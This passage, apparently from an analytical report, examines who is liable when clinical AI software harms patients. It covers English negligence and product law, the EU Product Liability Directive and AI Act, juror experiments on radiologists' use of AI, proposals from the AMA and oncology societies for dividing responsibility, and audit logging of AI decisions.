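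The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, has examined how existing law applies to AI. Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted its final statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, which the group published on 7 July 2026 (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). The statement does not bind judges, but the law firm Mills & Reeve expects it to influence them (*FutureProof*, 2026).

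*UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), by the law firm Clyde & Co, applies the taskforce's statement to medicine. A doctor may be found negligent if she does not understand a tool well enough or fails to oversee its output. If she relied on it reasonably and it was wrong, her lawyers will argue that she did not breach her duty. If that argument succeeds, the claim against her would fail, and the patient would have to consider suing the developer or supplier. English law therefore does not hold a doctor liable just because she made the final decision.

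A doctor could also be negligent for not using software. The taskforce gives the example of a radiologist who does not use a system that is highly effective at finding tumours and available at a reasonable cost. This is a legal counterpart to Funer and Wiesing's view that doctors have a duty to consider a proven tool. Few programs that advise on treatment have the kind of evidence that would make such a negligence claim convincing.

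The taskforce also considers when a developer owes patients a duty of care. According to the barrister Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, the developer of scan-reading software may owe this duty if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, that radiologists would struggle to detect them, and that they would cause harm. The same reasoning would cover a hidden fault in a program that recommends doses. But a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer could not easily have predicted how the software would go wrong.

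Developers of decision support may also benefit from leaving the final decision to a clinician. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the taskforce's view that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system does without human input. This is reasonable if the clinician can catch the system's errors, but if she can't, her involvement makes the developer less likely to be liable without making the patient safer.

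Patients treated by the National Health Service have an additional protection, because a hospital trust has a non-delegable duty of care. The trust remains answerable to the patient for care it has entrusted to others. Mills & Reeve explain that a trust therefore cannot escape liability for a defective diagnostic tool by blaming the developer, although it can seek a contribution from the developer afterwards. This spares the patient from working out which organisation was at fault. The duty probably does not help the patient if nobody was careless, because the claim would still be for negligence.

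NHS doctors rarely pay damages themselves. NHS Resolution, which handles claims against the service, confirms in its *Guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* that its schemes cover care involving AI. It considers claims against NHS organisations far more likely than claims against developers. It also advises clinicians to document their reasons for following or overriding a recommendation, and hospitals to record which version of a tool was used. Documenting reasons in both cases avoids the problem, discussed earlier, of placing a burden only on clinicians who disagree with the tool.

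A patient may struggle to prove what caused the harm if nobody can reconstruct why the software recommended a dose. The taskforce thinks experts could find out in some cases by experimenting with the program, for example by running it again with different inputs. This is possible only if the hospital or developer has kept the same version. Mandagere notes that if a developer should have recorded the inputs but did not, a court may interpret the remaining evidence in the patient's favour. In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords allowed claims by people with mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, who could not show which employer's asbestos had made them ill. They only had to show that each employer had materially increased the risk. The taskforce suggests that courts could take a similar approach when a black box makes proof impossible, but no court has yet done so.

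### Whether software is a product

Product liability could help a patient when neither the doctor nor the developer was careless. In Great Britain, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets people claim for injuries from defective products without proving fault. But Parliament wrote it with physical goods in mind, and the taskforce thinks software supplied on its own will probably fall outside it. Clyde & Co suggest that radiology equipment with built-in AI might be covered, while a chatbot might not. A patient's right to compensation could therefore depend on whether a faulty model was built into a scanner or supplied over the internet.

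Lawyers disagree about whether standalone software is excluded. An article from barristers at Outer Temple Chambers traces the traditional view to *St Albans v International Computers*, in which software counted as goods only if it came on something physical, such as a disk. It argues that a later European ruling, *The Software Incubator*, has weakened this view. That ruling concerned commercial agents, so an English court might not follow it in a case about an injured patient.

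The Medical Protection Society, which defends and indemnifies doctors, is campaigning for Parliament to classify AI systems as products subject to strict liability, so that developers share responsibility for defects. The society's *Closing the AI liability gap* (June 2026) describes the risk that a doctor who rejects good AI advice may face a negligence claim, while one who follows bad advice may become the "liability sink" described in the previous section.

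It illustrates the problem with two invented cases. In the first, a 69-year-old woman takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and has recently had diarrhoea and vomiting. Software recommends a higher dose, her GP agrees, and a week later she needs surgery for severe bleeding. In the second, a radiologist, reassured when software finds nothing on a chest X-ray, misses a lung cancer. When doctors diagnose it six months later, it has spread and they can offer only palliative treatment.

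The society warns that the doctors could be "wholly liable" in such cases. This is possible but not inevitable, since a court would first ask whether each doctor had acted reasonably. The warfarin case is a weak example of unfairness because the patient had reported her recent illness, which was a reason to be careful with the dose. The lung cancer case is stronger if competent radiologists often miss that kind of abnormality. The society also has an interest in reducing claims against its members, but it is right that a patient may have no practical way to sue the developer, which makes the doctor or hospital the obvious defendant.

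The Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 gives ministers powers to regulate product safety, but Medical Protection points out that it does not settle who is liable for AI. The Law Commission, which recommends reforms to Parliament, is consulting on the issue from 8 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. Its *Product liability* sets out provisional proposals to count software and AI systems as products, however suppliers deliver them, and to let courts presume a defect in some cases that are exceptionally hard to prove. The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, so any new law is some way off.

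### European Union

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers standalone AI systems as well as AI inside devices. According to Mondaq's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The new rules apply only to products placed on the market after that date, according to Weightmans' *The Law Commission has launched its first review of product liability law*. Patients harmed by older programs will generally have to rely on the previous rules.

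Under the directive, a developer can be liable for an unsafe update or for the way a system changes as it continues to learn, and it cannot exclude this liability in its contract with a hospital. Medical Protection also explains that a court may presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is at least probable. The developer can then try to disprove it.

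In the second of the four cases, the man whose cancer returned could therefore sue the developer without proving carelessness. He would still have to show that the program was probably defective, not just that it was wrong about him. Carelessness by the oncologist would not reduce what the developer owed him, although the developer might recover part of the money from her or the hospital. He could also sue the oncologist under national law, because the directive does not remove her duty of care.

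EU product liability law still applies in Northern Ireland under the post-Brexit agreements, and Medical Protection expects the directive to take effect there on 9 December 2026. From then on, a cancer patient in Belfast could have a claim against a software developer that a patient in London with the same injury would not have.

The EU's AI Act (2024) deals with safety, not compensation. It classes AI medical devices as high-risk if an outside body must assess them before sale, which includes much of the software that advises on treatment. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limitations, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or override the output. Hospitals must assign oversight to staff with the necessary training and authority. These duties place some of the responsibility for automation bias on the developer and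 the hospital, whereas final responsibility, as Eckardt and colleagues use the term, places all of it on the oncologist.

An EU amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The delay may also affect compensation, because under the directive a court must presume that a product is defective if the patient shows that it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question. Until the oversight duties apply, patients cannot rely on a breach of them to trigger this presumption.

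### How jurors might judge the doctor

No reported judgment appears to have decided whether an oncologist was negligent for following or rejecting a machine-learning recommendation. NHS Resolution notes that English case law has not clarified the standard of care for AI, and Mondaq's *Doctors, bots and the buck* made a similar point in June 2026. Claims often take years to reach court, so the lack of judgments does not show that no patients have been harmed.

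Juries decide many malpractice cases in the United States, and Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how jurors might react in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025. About 650 American adults read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing a brain bleed, and about 680 read about one who had missed lung cancer. Each participant read a randomly assigned version in which there was no AI, the AI had also missed the abnormality, or the AI had found it. Some also learned the AI's error rate. All then said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and the researchers counted a "no" as siding with the patient.

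2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the main results:

| What participants read | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| There was no AI | 56.3% | 64–65% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 64–65% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants knew how often it missed abnormalities | 34.0% | 56.4% |

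A radiologist who made a mistake was much more likely to lose the case if the AI had correctly contradicted them than if they had not used AI. If the AI had made the same mistake, the radiologist did no better than one without AI, since the small differences could be due to chance. The harsher verdicts may have been fair, because a warning that a scan may show a bleed is a good reason to look again.

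How strong that reason is depends on how often such warnings are false. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) explains that when some participants in the brain bleed case learned the false omission rate, the share of the AI's negative results that are wrong, the proportion siding with the patient fell from half to a third. In the lung cancer case, the fall was small enough to be due to chance. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants given error rates also judged radiologists who had disagreed with the AI less harshly. Lawyers for an oncologist would therefore have good reason to tell the jury how often the software was wrong, but they could do so only if the developer or hospital had measured it.

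A second experiment tested whether people would be less likely to find a breach of duty if the radiologist had read the scan twice. In the case, described in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and the patient then received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse and caused permanent injury. Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that the researchers randomly assigned 282 people to one of two versions. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had looked at the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had looked both before and after seeing the AI's result.

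The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so participants were giving credit for the extra care. An oncologist could take similar care by writing down her own plan before opening the software's recommendation, then reconsidering her plan. This might help her in court, but the myeloma experiment suggests it would not necessarily stop her from deferring to the software.

In *Calibrating AI Reliance*, an opinion article in *JAMA Health Forum*, Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers (2025) argue that doctors are expected to show superhuman judgment about when to trust AI, because others may blame them both for relying on wrong advice and for rejecting correct advice. The experiments support part of this argument. Participants judged radiologists more harshly for rejecting a correct result, but not for making the same mistake as the AI. Hospitals might still worry that doctors will agree with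 the software just to avoid having its output used against them in court.

These results apply only partly to oncologists. A scan either shows a bleed or does not, and the participants knew that the radiologist was wrong. A treatment decision is harder to judge, because a patient can die after a well-chosen treatment and nobody can observe what would have happened with the alternative. Jurors might be less willing to treat software's disagreement with a treatment plan as proof of a mistake, or they might assume the software was right because the patient died. The participants also read short summaries and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the case with each other. In England, a judge decides clinical negligence claims without a jury.

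In an earlier experiment on treatment advice, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. They did not similarly favour a doctor who rejected advice to give non-standard care and gave standard care instead.

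This suggests that jurors may not share the strong preference for standard care that Price and colleagues found in the law. The oncologist who overrode the software and gave the man with colon cancer the full dose might therefore be less protected from liability than her guideline suggests. But participants in this study did not hear experts explain the guideline, and such testimony would probably help her in a real trial.

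## Proposals for dividing responsibility among doctors, hospitals and developers

A World Health Organization survey of Europe from November 2025, cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *AI liability*, found that fewer than one in ten countries had liability standards for mistakes by medical AI. Doctors' organisations, companies and lawmakers have therefore proposed their own ways of dividing responsibility.

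One way to judge these proposals is by whether each party would answer for what it can know and control. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest doctors' organisation in the United States, uses almost the same test in a non-binding governance framework it released on 13 October 2026. Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* reports that the AMA wants health care providers to assign accountability by each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The AMA wrote the framework for software that performs clinical functions itself, but the test works equally well for software that only advises.

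The test also makes economic sense. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. In a hypothetical case, a fault in a dosing program causes $10,000 of harm a year at each of 100 hospitals, and the developer could correct it for $200,000. If the developer had to pay for the harm, it would recover the cost of the correction in less than three months. If each hospital paid for its own share, none would have a good reason to spend $200,000, and none could correct the model itself.

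### The American Medical Association's proposals

In a late October issue brief on liability, the AMA's main claim was that physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI each have distinct responsibilities (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The AMA also argued that physicians should not have to act as the safeguard between the software and the patient when they do not control much of its development and deployment.

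In November, the AMA called for federal and state legislation. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes the proposal. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Hospitals, insurers and vendors would be responsible for harmful errors if they had required doctors to use a particular product. Physicians would be protected if they used a product as intended and it still injured a patient.

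*AI liability* proposes a similar structure but describes the duties in more detail. Developers answer for the design, the training data, their claims about performance, and telling customers about updates. Hospitals answer for choosing the software, testing it locally and training staff. Clinicians answer for using it appropriately and for checking its advice as thoroughly as the risk requires. The proposal would also require a clinician to make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment, so it combines clinicians' final authority with shared liability.

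In August 2026, the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework on physicians' duties with the Digital Medicine Society, a non-profit organisation. TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress* reports that physicians are still ultimately responsible under this framework for decisions that reflect the patient's goals. This responsibility covers the choice of treatment, not liability for hidden software faults, so it does not contradict the call for a liability shield.

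According to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026), the issue brief also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which are promises to cover someone else's losses. If a developer's contract makes a cancer clinic cover the cost of claims over the software, the clinic may end up paying for a fault in training data it has never seen. Such a clause fails the test, but a narrower one could pass, for example if it made the clinic pay only when its doctors used the software for a type of cancer that the developer had clearly excluded.

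Contracts can also protect a developer by leaving final decisions to doctors. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable, because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. This defence did not depend on whether the doctors could have detected an error in the tool.

Some of the AMA's proposals meet its own test better than others. In one of its examples, software bases a plausible recommendation on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may be unable to verify it. If the software does not show the data it used, the developer should be responsible for that. But if the screen shows that a test is out of date, the oncologist should order a new one.

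The rule about compulsory use is mostly sound, since a hospital that orders doctors to use a program has made that decision for them. But the AMA's earlier policy went too far by assigning "all applicable liability" to whoever issues the mandate (quoted in Nashville Medical News, *AMA advances new principles to put AI into practice*). An oncologist who has to consult a program can still read the patient's chart, and should be held responsible for not doing so.

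NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the AMA's House of Delegates, its policymaking body, voted on 9 November to seek laws protecting physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or reject its recommendation. Such laws would help oncologists who fear that overriding the software will count against them in court. But unconditional protection would also cover a radiologist who dismissed a correct warning without looking at the scan again. A better law would protect only doctors who considered the advice and had a medical reason to reject it.

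The order in which legislators adopt the proposals also matters. The AMA wants vendors, manufacturers and distributors to be liable for defective products. If a state shielded doctors from liability before settling whether software counts as a product, an injured patient might have nobody to sue.

The AMA represents doctors and has an interest in moving liability elsewhere. Its argument may still be right, but its proposals favor doctors most where they depart from the test. According to Medical Economics' *AMA panel calls for transparency, federal oversight to address rapid AI expansion*, one speaker on an AMA panel took a different view, saying physicians should understand that they are "ultimately responsible for patient outcomes". He also wanted developers to disclose more.

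### What developers, hospitals and patients want

AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current methods for evaluating medical devices that use generative AI. Bettelheim reports that the group also opposes post-sale monitoring that adds burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. These positions concern regulation and don't address who should compensate a patient.

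The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in the US Congress in June 2025, would favour developers more directly. It would protect them from many civil claims over errors that occur when a professional such as a doctor uses their software, provided that the developers publish information about its design and limitations. The professional would remain legally responsible for her advice. This disclosure would benefit oncologists by giving them some of the knowledge they now lack. But developers cannot disclose faults they do not know about, and the myeloma experiment suggests that doctors may disregard even the limitations that are disclosed. The bill would therefore leave doctors responsible for some errors that only the developer could prevent.

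Some companies may not want that much protection. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, told TechNation that many companies and trade associations think placing liability solely on the user would "kill the market", because customers would be reluctant to buy the products. This is a doctors' representative's account of what companies think, but the reasoning is plausible, since a hospital's lawyers may well advise against software if the hospital and its doctors would have to pay for every fault in it.

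Hospitals generally want developers to monitor how the software performs, arguing that flaws in a black box are hard to identify. Developers can inspect the model and compare results from many customers, but they cannot learn that patients at one hospital are relapsing more often than predicted unless the hospital tells them. Each has information the other needs, so both should have a duty to monitor the software and share what they find.

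Patients' views are harder to establish. KFF's *Rules Governing Human Oversight of AI in Health Care* cites polling in which more adults were open to health applications of AI if a human did a final review. This does not mean they want the doctor to bear all the liability for the result. KFF also reports that California has enacted a law requiring health facilities to ensure that clinicians retain independent judgement when they use clinical AI tools. The law places a duty on the organisation that controls workload and staff policies, which an individual oncologist cannot change.

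### What oncology societies say

The American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO), the main US professional society for cancer doctors, published its *Principles for the Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Oncology* in 2024. Under its principle of accountability, developers should assume responsibility for their models' decisions and comply with legal, regulatory and ethical standards. ASCO also wants institutions to have policies that protect the autonomy of clinicians and patients. These principles are hard to reconcile with the idea that responsibility "undoubtedly" rests with the oncologist alone, though they do not settle who pays for an injury.

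The European Society for Medical Oncology (ESMO) puts more emphasis on the clinician. Its *ESMO Guidance on the Use of Large Language Models in Clinical Practice* (2025) distinguishes between tools for patients, tools for health professionals, and background systems, such as those that extract data from records. For tools that support professionals, ESMO asks for formal validation, transparent limitations and explicit human accountability for clinical decisions. It asks institutions to test background systems before use, monitor them, and revalidate them when processes or data sources change.

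ESMO's guidance clearly requires a person to make the decision, but it is less clear about who is responsible if that person reasonably relied on a wrong output. It does recognise that hospitals have work to do that an oncologist cannot do herself. If a background system leaves a drug allergy out of a patient's summary, the oncologist reading it may not know that a language model wrote it.

### When the developer accepts liability

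A developer has more reason to accept liability if its software works without a doctor's judgement. The best-known example of such software is IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in a year. The AMA's *Why health care AI can't replace medicine's human component* describes it as the first AI application the FDA cleared to make such a diagnosis without a specialist's review.

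Michael Abràmoff, an ophthalmologist, invented autonomous software that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. In *Lessons Learned About Autonomous AI* (2020), he, Tobey and Char argued that developers of such software should be liable for harm from its diagnoses when clinics use it properly and for its authorised purpose. His company took out malpractice insurance to cover this. The arrangement works well because a family doctor usually cannot read retinal photographs well enough to correct the software, while the developer can measure how often it is wrong. In the main trial, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes, the software detected about 87% of cases of the disease. An insurer can therefore expect it to miss about 13 of every 100 patients who have the disease and set a premium accordingly.

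Errors in software that recommends cancer treatment are hard to count because there is often no agreed correct answer. Specialists can't check a chemotherapy dose the way they check software's reading of a retinal photograph, by grading the photograph themselves. The best choice may also depend on the patient's priorities, which the developer cannot know in advance.

Having developers accept liability is meant to relieve doctors of it, but it could also threaten the oncologist's autonomy. A developer could hardly promise to pay for the results of a treatment plan that the oncologist had changed, so it would probably accept liability only if she followed the recommendation exactly. She would lose that protection whenever she overrode the software, which would give her a strong reason never to do so.

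Developers could accept liability for narrow tasks in cancer care where a pathologist can check the result, such as counting cells that carry a certain protein. The American Medical Association's (AMA's) billing codes already classify AI services as assistive, augmentative or autonomous. National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition* reports that a proposed extension would let hospitals bill for some analyses that software produces without a physician at the point of care. The AMA's earlier policy said that developers of autonomous clinical systems must accept liability for system failures. In its June 2026 policies, however, the AMA says AI should be an assistive tool and not make decisions autonomously, so it seems unlikely to support extending this model to the choice of cancer treatment.

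Another proposal is to compensate patients without asking who was at fault. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) argue for this in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, because AI will make fault harder to prove. New Zealand already has a general scheme that pays for injuries caused by medical treatment, and patients there usually cannot sue for compensation. Such a scheme would help patients who were harmed even though the developer, hospital and oncologist had all been careful.

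With a no-fault compensation fund, someone would still have to decide whether the treatment caused the injury. Under New Zealand's law, a treatment's failure to achieve the desired result is not enough to establish an injury, so a patient who relapsed after too low a dose could still struggle to get compensation. Developers would also have less reason to correct faults unless those with worse records had to pay more into the fund.

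### Records that show what went wrong

All these proposals, except no-fault compensation, depend on finding out what happened. The record has to show which version of the model ran, which facts about the patient it received, what it advised, how certain it was, and what appeared on the doctor's screen. It also has to show what the doctor did and why. In the earlier example of a woman with failing kidneys who received a full dose of chemotherapy, such a record could point to different parties:

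| What the record shows | Who has most to answer for |
|---|---|
| The hospital's computer system sent the program an old kidney test, and the screen did not show the date | The hospital, and the developer if it designed the screen |
| The program received the current test, and the developer knew it gave unsafe doses in kidney failure but told nobody | The developer |
| The screen clearly warned against using the program in kidney failure, and the oncologist ignored the warning | The oncologist |
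| Everyone had taken reasonable care, and the error was of an unknown kind | Nobody deserves blame, but the family still needs an explanation and perhaps compensation |

A language model's written reasoning may leave out the findings that led to a decision, so it is not a reliable record of how the decision was made. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called Decision2Care that makes decisions without generating text. It gives a model a series of questions with fixed answer options, such as which diagnosis is most likely or whether to order a certain test. The model assigns a probability to each option, and a separate part of the program applies fixed rules to those probabilities. For example, it orders a blood test if the model's probability that the patient needs one is 0.5 or more. The program logs each question, the patient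 information available at that point, the probabilities and the rule applied.

A reviewer can see which options the program considered and when its assessment changed. In one patient, the program's estimated probability of a blood clot in the lung was 0.45 after an abdominal scan and 0.96 after a chest scan. The reviewer can also remove a result and run the case again. When Bao and colleagues removed two blood tests used to diagnose pancreatitis, accuracy in patients with that disease fell by 54 percentage points, while removing the imaging reports made no difference. In the four cases where the program gave a wrong answer with high confidence, they traced each decision to a single imaging report. An investigator could then check whether the report was wrong or the program had misinterpreted it, which would help identify who was responsible.

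The researchers tested Decision2Care on the records of 546 past emergency admissions for 12 diseases. It diagnosed 86.5% correctly, compared with 86.1% to 91.7% for a language-model agent run on three different models. Decision2Care took about two seconds per patient, while the agent took more than 90, so it is practical to rerun a case many times with Decision2Care.

None of the 12 diseases was cancer, and no doctor used the program to treat a patient. Bao and colleagues also did not test whether investigators given these logs would agree about who was at fault. The logs show which information changed the program's answer, but the model that produces the probabilities is still opaque. Bao and colleagues call for prospective trials, which would follow new patients.

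Recording the doctor's decisions is more controversial. *AI liability* recommends logging every override with a brief reason, which could create the pressure to agree discussed earlier. An oncologist who receives 200 recommendations a year and overrides ten would have to write ten notes, and could avoid them all by agreeing. A hospital could instead ask for her reasons in a random 5% of all cases. She would still write about ten notes a year, but agreeing would no longer save her any work. But the sample would include one of her overrides only about once every two years, so the hospital would learn little about why she disagrees.

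A third option is for the oncologist to record her own plan and reasons before she sees the software's advice. The system can then register a disagreement without her having to write anything more, and the record shows whether she changed her mind after seeing the advice. Recording a plan first takes time in every case, so hospitals might reserve it for decisions with serious consequences, such as whether to give chemotherapy.

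Who can read the records also matters. An oncologist may be candid about her reasons if a safety team uses them to find faults in the software, but much less so if her manager ranks doctors by how often they disagree with it. A patient's lawyer may need the same records to establish what happened, so hospitals cannot promise to keep them private. The AMA's proposed protection for doctors who decline advice could reduce the pressure, especially if it required a medical reason.

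There appears to be no direct evidence on how much doctors change their behaviour when their overrides are logged. Researchers could give doctors simulated cases in which some of the advice is wrong, and randomly assign them to explain only their overrides, a sample of all their decisions, or nothing. If those who had to explain only their overrides accepted more of the wrong advice than the others, hospitals would have good reason to choose one of the other methods.
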